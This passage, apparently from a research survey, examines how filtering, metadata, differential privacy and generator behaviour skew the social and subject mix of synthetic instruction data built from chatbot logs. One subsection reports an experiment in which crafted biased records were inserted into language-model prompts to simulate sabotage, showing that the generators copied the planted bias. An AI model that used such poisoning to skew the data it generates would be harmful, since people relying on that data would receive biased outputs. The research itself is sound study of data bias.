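The difference between products is especially clear in India. In data from November 2025, Anthropic classed 45.2% of Indian users' work tasks on Claude as software-related, the highest share of any country. But in *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from Indian users and found that only 7.6% of the conversations were about computer programming. The categories differ, and Anthropic counted only conversations that matched a catalogue of occupational tasks, but these differences can hardly explain a sixfold gap. A developer who used the Claude data to decide what instructions to generate for Indian users would produce a much higher share of coding examples than one who used the ChatGPT histories.

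Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays for small online tasks. Each participant exported their complete ChatGPT history, and a program on their computer removed names and contact details before upload. The dataset contains 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, along with each participant's stated age and gender.

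Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as paid work. The researchers sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 standard categories, then had an algorithm group similar conversations without a fixed list. The algorithm's groups showed differences between countries that the standard categories had hidden. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2%. Health was the largest in India and Brazil, current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria, and questions about religion were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice, so an audit that used only such broad categories could find the right amount of practical guidance in a dataset with no religious questions.

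Language also varied with the purpose of the conversation. When Indian participants asked ChatGPT to carry out a task, 88.6% of the conversations were in English, compared with 68.7% when they were sharing feelings or reflections. Most of this difference arose because the two kinds of conversation covered different topics, rather than because people changed language within a topic. Still, English-only filtering would remove a larger share of the conversations in which people shared feelings or reflections.

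This sample is also biased. Two thirds of the participants were men, with the share ranging from 45% in Brazil to 77% in India, and the median age in Pakistan was 24. All of them did paid work online and were willing to sell their chat histories, and many were students. The study can't provide national averages, but it shows needs that a log dominated by Americans, Russians and Chinese might easily miss.

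### What nobody recorded

The only information WildChat has about a person is a scrambled IP address, the country and state inferred from that address, and some technical details of the request. An IP address identifies a connection, so a family, a university or an office can appear as one user, and one person with a phone and a laptop can appear as two. Someone in Shanghai who connects through a server in Los Angeles is recorded as being in the United States. Deng and colleagues mention such workarounds as one possible source of the Chinese conversations in ShareGPT.

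To reduce the problem, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped every address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but about 21% of the conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* instead merged addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 people. Both methods are reasonable, but an auditor could get different shares for the same group depending on which one she chose.

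No large public log states users' gender or includes account names from which researchers could infer it. OpenAI does have users' names and matches them against lists of typically masculine and feminine names, but this method excludes people whose names are neither. OpenAI also omits from its country comparisons any country where at least half of the names can't be classified.

Suppose this method classifies 70% of users, and 52% of those have feminine names, which is 36.4% of all users. The true share of women could be anywhere from 36.4% to 66.4%, depending on the remaining 30%, even if every classification were right. Some will be wrong, because Andrea is usually a man in Italy and a woman in Germany, and people open accounts under nicknames or share a relative's. The method also excludes some communities far more than others. Many Sikh first names, such as Harpreet, are used by both sexes,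 and Chinese names written in Latin letters lose the characters that often hint at gender. The method also can't recognise people who are neither men nor women. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for some misclassification, but not for people the method never counted.

The four-country study offers a limited check on OpenAI's name-based findings. OpenAI lists Brazil among the countries where feminine names most clearly predominate and Pakistan among those where masculine names do. The study participants' own answers agree with this pattern, as 55% of the Brazilians said they were women and 76% of the Pakistanis said they were men. But people who do paid tasks on Clickworker may have a different balance of men and women from ChatGPT users.

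Smaller datasets record more about each person. For *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 paid volunteers chatted with a model about two tasks of their own choosing, then gave their age, gender, education and occupation. During the chats, they noted privately why they sent particular messages. In one example, a routine request for help preparing for a trip came from an anxious person with little experience of travelling abroad. Frontier models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation, so pipelines that have a model guess the user and motive behind a query may guess wrong. The volunteers were mostly aged 18 to 34 with at least an undergraduate degree, so the dataset contains little about older people or those who left school early. Older people are also scarce in Karnam and colleagues' sample of donated histories, where only four of 300 participants were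 65 or over.

Even these richer datasets don't identify disabled users or speakers of particular dialects. Standard language detectors can't identify the dialect speakers, since they are unreliable even for whole languages written in an unexpected script. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the labels for Hindi and Urdu in Latin letters, and for messages that mix languages, so unreliable that they recorded only whether a conversation from India, Nigeria or Pakistan was in English. Millions of people type this way every day, and a log's language statistics may count their messages as another language.

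## What selection, metadata and privacy protection do to the mix

Filtering, metadata and privacy protection can each change the shares of groups and subjects in the data. Zhu and colleagues built SynthQuestions, a dataset of a million instructions, from web pages and imagined users. It is a useful case because they published most of their counts and prompts.

### From 1.92 million conversations to 29,000 seeds

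Zhu and colleagues pooled 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, which they describe as human-labelled. Judging by the sizes they list, LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied about half of the pool, WildChat about a third and UltraChat about a tenth. But language models wrote UltraChat's 208,000 conversations, and the paper's table of statistics lists the dataset as synthetic. Some of the skew in the seeds may therefore come from those models rather than from human users.

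The developers then discarded every conversation that wasn't in English, along with incomplete ones and any that resembled the two main benchmarks they planned to use. Since nearly half of WildChat's turns are in other languages, the language rule alone probably removed several hundred thousand conversations. People who write only in Turkish, for example, are no longer represented in the data, and reweighting the remaining requests can't restore them.

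The developers then removed near-duplicates. An algorithm converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped requests whose similarity exceeded 0.85. The developers kept one request from each group and every request that resembled no other, which left 690,000 requests. After this step, the data reflect how many kinds of request there are rather than how many people made each one. If 1,000 people ask for a cover letter in much the same words and one person asks how to wash a body for burial, the seeds contain one request of each kind. Removing duplicates can therefore increase the share of rare subjects, and it also limits the influence of heavy users and automated traffic.

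Its effect on dialect is harder to predict. The same question in Indian and American English may well fall into one group, in which case only one version is kept. If developers choose that version at random, each dialect keeps roughly its share within the group. If they choose the most typical wording, they keep the more common dialect nearly every time. Zhu and colleagues don't say how they chose which version to keep.

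The last filter was the strictest. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave each request a point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Only the 29,000 requests that scored all seven points, about 4% of the 690,000, became seeds.

Many ordinary requests would fail this test. The earlier question about step 2 of the W-4 and a request to translate a hospital letter from Urdu would probably each lose a point on creativity. A filter like this could remove most of what some users ask for while keeping many requests to design software. This is an inference from the criteria, since Zhu and colleagues didn't report how the mix of subjects changed.

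They did measure whether the filter helped overall. A small Llama 3 model trained on the 29,000 seeds scored 16.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of English requests on which GPT-4 compares answers, while the same model trained on WildChat scored 14.6. The filter picked out useful training examples, as judged by GPT-4. But a model can score higher on such a benchmark while getting worse at requests the benchmark doesn't contain. The filter's seven criteria also come from Arena Hard, the other main benchmark for the finished dataset, so a good score on Arena Hard partly reflects the overlap between the requests the filter selects and those in the test.

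### An imagined user for every page

The developers kept each seed request but not the circumstances of the person who wrote it. They had the model extract the request's key concepts, searched Google for them and took the top result as background. The model then invented a scene that explained who might have made the request and why.

Four hand-written examples showed the model what to do. They describe an Etsy seller, a high-school student who wants to turn $100 into more money, a web developer, and a student with a bug in a machine-learning program. All four call the user "he", although none of the requests indicates anyone's sex, and the request about the $100 doesn't mention school. If the model learned from these examples that users are men interested in business and code, the imagined users would show an association bias that didn't come from real users. The effect on the final dataset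 might be small, because people usually write to chatbots in the first person and don't mention their sex.

Zhu and colleagues generated the new instructions from web pages. Most of the pages came from FineWeb, a large collection of English pages, and the rest were about mathematics and code. For each page, a smaller Llama 3 model generated a user with a motive, then a request that this user might make. The seeds and their scenes served only as examples in the prompt. They could influence the kind of user generated and the phrasing of the request, while the page supplied most of the subject matter. The study did not vary the seeds while keeping the pages fixed, so the influence of the original users on the million instructions is unknown.

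The preference for difficult requests is easier to trace. The developers prompted the model to write something "challenging for the most capable AI" and listed the seven qualities again. Before any filtering, 45% of the synthetic requests received full marks, compared with 4% of the deduplicated real ones. Discarding everything below three points removed less than 1%. The developers then sorted the requests by topic and kept the highest-scoring ones in each, which again favoured complexity.

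Two of the printed examples show who may disappear as a result. One starts from a page about thyroid nodules, according to which more than 20% of people have a nodule that a doctor can feel. The model generated a medical researcher who wants to design a diagnostic tool. A woman who has just found a lump in her neck would ask something different, and her question would probably score lower. The other page advertises house cleaning for older people. For this one, the model generated a family caregiver who wants a cost-benefit analysis, so the request is about the older person but comes from someone else. A few printed examples can't establish how often this happens.

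The table combines the reported counts with the losses that each step could cause. The last column is inference throughout.

| Step | Requests left | What the step could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Pool seven datasets | 1.92 million | People who don't use these services |
| Drop non-English conversations, near-duplicates and other unsuitable ones | 690,000 | Speakers of other languages, and how common each request was |
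| Keep only requests with full marks | 29,000 | Simple, personal and purely factual requests |
| Add a web page and an imagined user | 29,000 | The real user's circumstances |
| Generate from new web pages and keep the best in each topic | 1 million | Subjects that are rare on the English web, and simple requests again |

Zhu and colleagues report high diversity scores for SynthQuestions. It ranked first among the synthetic datasets they compared on the Vendi Score, which rises with the number of distinct kinds of item in a sample. Its vocabulary was also more varied than that of any other synthetic set, though less varied than WildChat's (77 against 87 on their scale). These scores measure how varied the requests are but don't show whose they are, and the study has no test of social bias.

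The dataset's safety check could itself introduce a skew. A classifier flagged 4.3% of the dataset as potentially harmful, and more than four fifths of the flagged requests fell under "specialized advice", which covers medical, legal and financial questions. The developers said they would remove potentially harmful content before release, but also that they considered most of this category harmless. If they removed everything flagged, most of the lost requests would be questions about health, law and money.

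### Metadata that leave out the speaker

SynthQuestions includes real requests in the generator's prompt, but *CodecLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the generator only a description of each seed query. A model is prompted to reduce the query to one use case and at most three short skills that are "transferable" to similar questions. For example, a request to describe the end of a championship game in the voice of a sports commentator becomes "creative writing", with the skills "role-play" and "sports". The generator then writes several new requests that fit this use case and these skills. Its prompt contains no examples, so that it can't copy them.

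Suppose a tenant in Bengaluru types "Owner is telling to vacate by month end only, but he is not returning my advance. What all I can do?" In Indian English, the owner is the landlord and the advance is the deposit. A plausible description of this query is "legal advice", with the skills "tenancy law" and "negotiation". This omits the dialect, the country, the deposit, the deadline and which side of the dispute the user is on.

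The generator has to replace these details with its own. It could write about a renter in Ohio whose landlord has kept a $1,500 deposit, or about a landlord who wants a polite letter asking a tenant to leave. Both fit the description, but neither would teach a model what "advance" means or what the law is in Karnataka.

These two requests are invented. If an American tenant asks the same question in standard American English and the model produces the same description, the generator receives exactly the same prompt, so the propagation slope for dialect is zero whatever the generator writes. Dialect skew in the log doesn't carry over to the output. Collecting more Indian queries wouldn't change the output's mix of dialects either, because that mix depends on the generator.

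This holds only for traits that don't affect the metadata. If Indian users ask about different subjects, their requests will produce different use cases and skills, and that difference can carry into the synthetic data.

Wang and colleagues also shuffled CodecLM's descriptions. To reach 200 descriptions, they paired use cases from some seeds with skills from others and checked the results by hand for unreasonable combinations. The shuffling could separate the subjects a group asks about from the tasks it needs help with. If many seeds ask for translations of medical letters, for example, the new descriptions could pair translation with sports and medicine with creative writing. The shuffling could also break up a stereotyped pairing, but they didn't look for either effect.

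They did test incomplete metadata, by deleting part of it at random and having the generator write more requests from the remainder to keep the total the same. With 60% of the metadata left, the trained model performed nearly as well as with all of it. This is reassuring for a developer with few seeds, but it isn't evidence that losing a small group would be harmless, because random deletion removes about the same proportion of every group.

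The average score might not reveal such a loss. If a group wrote 2% of the test requests and the share of good answers it got fell from 80% to 40%, the overall score would fall by 0.8 percentage points, or fewer than two questions on the 218-question benchmark the researchers used for this test. All four of their main benchmarks were in English. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may inherit bias from the generator, and that seeds may differ from the requests the model later receives.

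### Selecting rare skills on purpose

Selection can also favour rare kinds of request. For Infinity Instruct Subject, the dataset of 1.5 million instructions described earlier, Du and colleagues kept every request in their pool that had at least one tag that appeared fewer than 200 times. They also kept a random 30% of the requests with tags that appeared between 200 and 500 times. They selected other requests by difficulty or by the number of skills required.

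Under the frequency rule alone, a skill with 150 requests would keep all of them and a skill with 400 would keep about 120, so the rarer skill would end up with more seeds. In the accounting identity, selection would multiply the rarer skill's odds relative to the other skill by about 3.3.

However, a very small subject gets special protection only if its tag meets a minimum count. Before selection, Du and colleagues merged similar tags under the most frequent name and deleted tags that appeared fewer than 100 times, which they regarded as noise, leaving 21,378 tags. *Infinity Instruct* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related selection with a limit of 20. A skill that appeared 60 times would be noise under the first limit but worth keeping in full under the second. Deleting a tag doesn't delete the requests that carry it, but it removes one reason to keep them.

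The tags also describe knowledge and skills, not people. An 80-year-old who asks how to attach a photo to an email needs a common skill, so her request gets no protection even if hardly anyone her age is in the data. Few of the seeds came from chatbot users. WildChat and ShareGPT supplied under 6% by Du and colleagues' count, and most of the rest came from datasets that models had written. The prompt for the last step, which generates questions about the trained model's weaknesses, requires English, although the tags are in both Chinese and English.

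Selecting for variety seemed to improve the models. Du and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 instructions that covered wider or narrower ranges of material, and the trained models' benchmark scores rose with coverage. This gives developers a practical reason to keep rare subjects, whatever they think about fairness, but the scores don't show which users benefit.

### How private synthetic instructions are made

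Developers may also change queries before reusing them because people tell chatbots private things. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) used a model to look for personal details in 12,472 requests from a public dataset whose creators had tried to remove such details. The model flagged over 6,000. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 21% to 41% of the flagged details were truly sensitive, depending on the type. Deleting names and addresses is therefore unreliable. In companies that pay people to write or rate answers, those people also read the requests.

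Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that adding or removing any one record hardly changes the probability of any result, so that it is hard to tell from the result whether the record was there. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called ε. Apart from a tiny extra allowance, the probability of any result can change by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 20 when ε is 3 and 400 when ε is 6. These factors are worst-case limits, and practical leaks can be much smaller. In Yu and colleagues' test, models trained the ordinary way repeated fake phone numbers and addresses planted 100 times in the data, while models trained with ε near 6 repeated none of them.

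To provide the guarantee, a method has to limit how much each record can influence the result and then add enough random noise to hide that influence. This necessarily obscures rare requests more than common ones. If 10,000 people ask about Python, the result can hide each of them and still show that many people ask about it, but hiding the only person who asks about a rare disease means hiding that anyone asked.

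Yu and colleagues started from the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and filtered them before applying any privacy method.

| Filter | Requests left |
|---|---|
| Keep first requests from English conversations | 780,000 |
| Remove conversations with flagged content or redacted names | 500,000 |
| Remove exact duplicates | 310,000 |
| Remove requests that share a run of ten words or word fragments | 220,000 |
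| Remove other mass-produced patterns | 200,000 |

These ordinary filters removed four fifths of the log. Some of the losses matter little, such as the thousands of near-identical requests for articles about the chemical industry. But the second filter could remove a letter to a named relative or a frank question about sex. Of the 200,000 requests that remained, 180,000 served as training data.

In the first stage of the private method, the researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to write requests like the real ones. Each training example normally changes the model's weights a little, but private training caps the size of each change and adds noise to the total. The researchers then had the model write a million requests. Private training protects the model itself, so anything it writes has the same protection.

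The synthetic requests still differed from the real ones, so the second stage corrects their proportions. An algorithm sorts the synthetic requests into 1,000 clusters by meaning. Each real request counts toward the cluster it most resembles, which gives a histogram of what real users asked about. The method adds noise to each count, treats negative counts as zero, and draws synthetic requests from the clusters in the resulting proportions.

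This works well overall. The second stage raised the synthetic requests' MAUVE score from 0.912 to 0.975 at ε near 6. MAUVE measures how closely two collections of text match, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers also trained models on answers to the requests and had GPT-4 compare each model with a common baseline. The model trained on private synthetic requests won 67.8% of comparisons, and one trained on the real requests without privacy protection won 68.9%. But the test requests came from the same filtered, English-only log, and these scores are averages over all the test requests.

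### The same noise on large and small clusters

The noise in the histogram has a standard deviation of 10 for every cluster, regardless of size. With 180,000 real requests and 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 180 requests. The table compares this average cluster with illustrative clusters of 5,000 and 5 requests.

| True count | Range of 95% of noisy counts | Chance of zero or less | Chance of at least doubling |
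|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,980 to 5,020 | Practically none | Practically none |
| 180 | 160 to 200 | Practically none | Practically none |
| 5 | −15 to 25 | 31% | 31% |

The large cluster changes by less than half a percent in nearly every run. The small one has a 31% chance of disappearing, a 31% chance of at least doubling, and a 38% chance of ending up in between. Developers normally draw the noise once and keep the result, so chance largely determines whether the final dataset has any requests from the small cluster.

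Over many runs, the noise slightly favours small clusters, because the method sets negative counts to zero but leaves large positive ones alone. A cluster with 5 requests gets a count of about 7 on average, and a cluster with none gets about 4. But a developer uses only one run, and a small group can still vanish in it.

A developer could use fewer, larger clusters to reduce the effect of the noise. But rare subjects would share those clusters with common ones, and the histogram controls only how many requests come from each cluster, not which ones. Suppose 10% of the real requests in a cluster about renting concern India, but only 1% of the synthetic ones do. The method draws from the synthetic requests at random, so about 1% of those it selects from the cluster will concern India, however accurate the count is. Yu and colleagues found that more clusters improved the overall match up to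 a point, after which the gains stopped or reversed.

The second stage also can't restore a subject that the first stage lost. The clusters consist of synthetic requests, so a subject that the private model never writes about has no cluster of its own, and real requests about it count toward the nearest cluster. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the cluster with the fewest real requests contains Thai text, Chinese text and a stray pair of symbols. Its low count is expected, because the researchers had already removed the non-English conversations. Resampling then removes most of the non-English text that the private model produced anyway.

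Finally, the privacy guarantee applies to individual requests rather than to people. Someone who wrote 300 different requests still counts 300 times, so it doesn't correct the influence of heavy users. It also protects heavy users less than someone who wrote only one request.

### Which groups lose in practice

The clearest evidence that privacy protection has unequal effects comes from tables and images. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) tested three privacy-protecting methods for generating synthetic data, using census records, hospital records, shopping histories and handwritten digits. They compared the size of each class in the real and synthetic data, then trained simple classifiers on the synthetic data and tested them on real records.

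Two of the three methods changed the class sizes in opposite directions. PrivBayes, which adds noise to counts and sets any negative results to zero, made the classes more equal as privacy became stricter. The researchers call this a Robin Hood effect. PATE-GAN, which divides the real records among several models and adds noise to their combined outputs, generally made large classes larger and small ones smaller, a Matthew effect. The third method, DP-WGAN, preserved the proportions in the two-class datasets except under very strict privacy.

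Small classes tended to lose more accuracy under all three methods, even when their share of the data had grown, probably because noise can add records to a class without adding information. The same applies to a cluster with 5 real requests and a noisy count of 15, because the extra 10 requests contain only what was already in the generator. Equal shares in a private dataset are therefore weak evidence that it serves all groups equally well.

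Ganev and colleagues also found that when they cut the number of handwritten 8s to a tenth of the largest digit class, PATE-GAN produced no 8s, even with the privacy noise turned off. An auditor measuring how much privacy protection harms a group should therefore also run the same generator without the noise. Otherwise, the auditor may blame privacy protection for a loss that the generator would have caused anyway.

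PrivBayes and the second stage of Yu and colleagues' method both add noise to counts and set negative counts to zero, so a mild Robin Hood effect is plausible for chatbot requests. But the net effect is uncertain, because Yu and colleagues didn't compare groups or subjects, and their first stage is a different kind of method.

The first stage can at least distort the length of requests. Long requests produce larger updates to the model in training, so a low cap on update size reduces their influence more than that of short ones. Yu and colleagues found that low caps made the model write shorter requests, and they chose a higher cap as a compromise.

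Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, found a much larger effect with newer models. They trained five language models on interviews about how people had died, book summaries, and Reddit posts about mental health. In the detailed results for three of the models, the strictest privacy setting (ε = 1) made the output between 43% and 83% shorter than the output of models trained without privacy protection. The smallest reduction is about 43% because the non-private texts were 1.77 times as long as the private ones, which the abstract misreports as a 77% reduction. The private texts also had more grammatical errors and less varied wording.

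Shorter requests have less room for the details that distinguish users. "My landlord won't return my deposit" would fit far fewer people if it also mentioned the city, the month's notice and the two children. If private generators drop such details first, people in unusual circumstances lose more than others. However, Çano and Habernal measured length, not which details were missing.

Çano and Habernal also trained classifiers on the synthetic texts. Accuracy in identifying the cause of death fell only from 87–88% without privacy protection to 84–87% at the strictest setting, but accuracy in assigning books to one of 227 genres fell from 31–40% to 9–10%. The larger drop would be expected if small classes suffer most, since the whole collection has 16,559 summaries and many genres can have only a few dozen examples. Çano and Habernal instead attribute it to the difficulty of choosing among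 227 genres, and their overall accuracy figures can't separate the two explanations.

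## What the generator copies from the seeds and what it adds

A synthetic request can be skewed because the generator copied its examples, or because it would have written that way without them. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, shows how both causes can combine. Its developers took topics from the web and had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B write both the user's request and the answer. The topic influenced what each conversation was about, and the generator decided the wording and the details. The resulting data had too few simple one-part questions, unanswerable requests and casual chats, so the developers had the model write extra examples of these without a topic.

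### Copying the examples in the prompt

The most thorough test of copying is *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, the study mentioned earlier. The researchers used four open-weight models (Granite-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B) and datasets on income, reoffending, diabetes and thyroid disease, with a smaller check on bank marketing. In each setting, a model was given example records and generated 5,000 new ones, two at a time.

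In the first experiment, the researchers varied the share of examples that described a particular group, such as Black people in the income data. In all four models, the group's share of the output rose roughly linearly with its share of the examples. As the researchers increased the number of examples from 20 to 80, the output moved closer to the examples and further from what the model wrote by default.

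The models also copied links between traits. When the researchers raised the share of women with high incomes in the examples and kept men at 50%, high incomes became more common among women in the output. The share for men stayed near 50% with the larger models but rose somewhat too with Mistral-7B. In another test, the examples favoured Black women and white men over white women and Black men. Granite-8B reproduced this pattern, which can't be seen by looking at race or sex alone.

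In the last experiment, the researchers simulated sabotage by replacing 0%, 30% or 60% of the 80 real examples in each prompt with crafted records. In the reoffending data, the crafted records described Black defendants who had reoffended. The researchers measured fairness by the statistical parity difference, which subtracts one group's rate of an outcome from another's. The table gives its absolute value for Black and other defendants, in percentage points.

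| Generator | Real examples only | 30% crafted | 60% crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 13 | 25 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 38 | 43 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14 | 25 | 41 |
| Qwen-70B | 51 | 72 | 85 |

Every model copied the crafted records. But Qwen-70B also produced a gap of 51 points from real examples alone. In random sets of 80 real records, 95% of the gaps fell between 35 points in this direction and 11 points in the other, so Qwen-70B can't have copied its whole gap from the examples and must have added much of it.

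Judged by parity alone, the most heavily sabotaged diabetes data would look the fairest. The crafted records described people in their twenties with diabetes, which is less common at that age. As the share of these records rose to 60%, the gap between young and older people in Granite-8B's output shrank from 21 points to 3.

The main prompts told the models to "mirror the causal structure and feature-label distributions of the provided examples", so some of the copying was just the models following instructions. The copying persisted without that instruction, but the researchers tested this with only two of the four models, Granite-8B and Mistral-7B, and only on the reoffending data.

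### When the result would apply to instructions

For the same thing to happen with instructions, the generator's prompt has to include several real requests at once. Some pipelines do this, but CodecLM gives the generator only a description, and Evol-Instruct rewrites one request at a time. The trait also has to be visible in the requests. A table can have a column for race, but a request for help with a cover letter rarely mentions race. Names, dialect or subject may still hint at it. Finally, the generator has to use the examples as a sample of what to write, not just as a guide to the format. Many prompts for generating instructions call for new or different ones, which discourages copying.

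The number of examples in each prompt also matters. Self-Instruct used eight, fewer than the smallest number in the tabular experiments, and copying was already weaker at that number. If 2% of the seeds come from some group and each prompt contains eight seeds chosen at random, about 85% of the prompts will contain none from that group. This does no harm if the group's share of the output rises linearly with its share of the examples, because the average across prompts is still right. But if a single unusual example has no effect on the output, the group would disappear almost completely, and the tabular experiments don't rule this out.

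### People copy examples too

Paid human writers have the same tendency. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 English benchmarks whose creators had shown writers example questions. It identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples, such as "how long" or "what is the name". On average, 73% of the examples followed that pattern, as did 60.5% of the items people wrote. In five benchmarks, the pattern was more common in what people wrote than in the examples. In Quoref, one of the five, it appeared in 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the questions people wrote.

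Some of those questions would have started with "how long" anyway, since one benchmark was about how long events last. To measure the effect of the examples, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without them. "How long" appeared in 38% of the questions written without examples and 68% of those written with them. For "what is the name", the figures were 8% and 32%. The students also used fewer distinct patterns when they had examples.

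This small test of wording involved no social groups, but it separates the two sources of skew. The 38% came from the writers' habits, and the other 30 points came from the examples.

### What generators write by default

The best-known demonstration of the bias a generator adds is now dated, since it used the ChatGPT of 2023. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) asked for *New York Times* articles and specified only the topic. According to a classifier, 68.01% of the articles were set in North America and 0.69% in Africa.

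The researchers then tried what they called attributed prompts. Besides the topic, each prompt specified a subtopic, a length, a writing style and one of six world regions, all chosen at random. The resulting articles were spread fairly evenly across the regions, which the researchers confirmed by labelling 100 of them by hand. Topic classifiers trained on these articles were also more accurate on real articles (81.3% against 75.5%).

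Whether the articles generated from simple prompts were biased depends on what they are compared with. Real *New York Times* articles are also mostly set in North America, so the generated articles matched them fairly well overall. But an auditor who compared only the totals would have missed large differences within some topics. Real tennis articles, for example, were set in North America much more often than in Oceania, while the reverse was true of the generated ones, perhaps because of the Australian Open.

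With attributed prompts, the developer rather than the generator chooses the attributes, but the developer's choices aren't necessarily fair either. Choosing evenly among six regions gives Oceania as many articles as Asia. Changing the location may also leave the rest of the content American. One of the printed examples, written for the topic "federal budget", reports on cuts to the federal budget in Japan, which has no federal government.

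A developer could instead tell the generator to set, say, 20% of its articles in Africa and let it choose the region for each one, but this is less reliable. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tested whether models could choose between options at stated probabilities and found that their choices deviated considerably from those probabilities. Having the model first write a random string and base its choice on that reduced the deviation by 82% to 98% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Attributed prompting avoids the problem by drawing the region with an ordinary random number generator and putting it in the prompt.

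Instruction tuning may itself narrow what a generator writes about. *BARE* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B on writing posts for 20 internet discussion groups. In 500 attempts, the instruction-tuned version covered 14 groups. The base version, trained only to continue text, covered all but one, a group about religion. Most pipelines use instruction-tuned generators because they follow directions and write cleaner text.

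### Simulated users behave differently from real ones

Some developers use a generator to play the user throughout a conversation, as the Beam team did after each real opening message. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 models in this role, including two trained specifically to imitate people. They took English WildChat conversations about coding and writing, had a model summarise what each user wanted, and gave the summary to the simulator as its goal. Each simulator then talked to the same assistant.

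Another model described how each user behaved, such as how they phrased requests, gave background and reacted to answers. An algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. Their main measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two groups are spread across the clusters in the same proportions. As a baseline, they compared real users with other real users who had similar goals. The table shows this baseline and four of the simulators.

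| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (trained to imitate users) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

The best simulator was about nine times as far from real users on coding as other real users were, and about twenty times as far on writing. UserLM-8b's result is probably too favorable, because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Bigger models weren't consistently better. In a preliminary test on writing, a base version of one Qwen model came closer to real users than its tuned version, which fits the result in *BARE*.

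Mehri and colleagues also looked at which behaviours were missing when Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users in coding conversations. Real users were more often terse, businesslike and commanding. The simulated users were too enthusiastic and often included thanks, greetings and farewells. Because the simulators were given real users' goals, the differences are more in how people ask than in what they want. The study didn't compare social groups, but if people writing in a second language or on a phone tend to be terse, a simulator like this would under-represent them even if it covered all the topics they ask about.

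Switching to another company's model may not help much, because many of the simulators resembled one another. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, noticed a similar pattern in replies to Reddit posts. When a post asked whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives, models agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time, while many people made fun of the question. Text from GPT-4o-mini was also highly predictable to Qwen3-8B, another company's model, while human replies were much less predictable.

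### Real questions are shorter and more concentrated

Single synthetic questions can also differ from real ones. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw. They had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected 322 from 89 students through a survey. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words. The students' questions averaged 6.8, and one might be just "Timetable?"

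The students' questions were also concentrated on fewer subjects than the synthetic ones. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the synthetic ones, and the academic calendar, at 7.5% of the students' questions, didn't appear in the synthetic set. The generator wrote about internships four times as often as students did and about theses five times as often. The Gini index, which is 0 when all categories have equal shares and approaches 1 when one category has everything, was 0.59 for the real questions and 0.37 for the synthetic ones.

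Generating more questions would hardly have helped, because a random 165 of the synthetic questions already covered 93% of the categories in the full set. The rest mostly asked about other documents. About half of the students' questions had no single page that answered them, often because they needed live or personal information. A generator that starts from documents is unlikely to write many questions that the documents can't answer.

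This generator produced a more even mix than the real one, so generators don't always favour whatever is most common. This is probably because it worked through the documents, so a page about internships gets its share of questions whether or not anyone reads it. The survey may have exaggerated the difference in length, since people filling in a form have little reason to write full sentences.

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared real queries from the search logs of Denmark's national encyclopedia with synthetic ones that GPT-5.2 wrote from its articles. The real queries averaged 7 words, and a typical one was "human anatomy" in Danish. The synthetic queries averaged 10 to 20 words, counting two rewritten versions. One asked for a yes or no, with a brief justification, on whether impressionism differed fundamentally from earlier European painting. Judging by the synthetic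 queries, more than 90% of searches needed a language model's help to find a suitable article, but only 27.8% of the real queries did.

The earlier *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) also found that real search queries were shorter than synthetic ones, though it compared only 51 real and 31 synthetic queries. None of these three studies gave the generator real queries as examples, so their results reflect the generator's own tendencies with little to offset them. People also write more to a chatbot than in a search box, so the gap could well be smaller in instruction data.

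### How sampling can sharpen a skew

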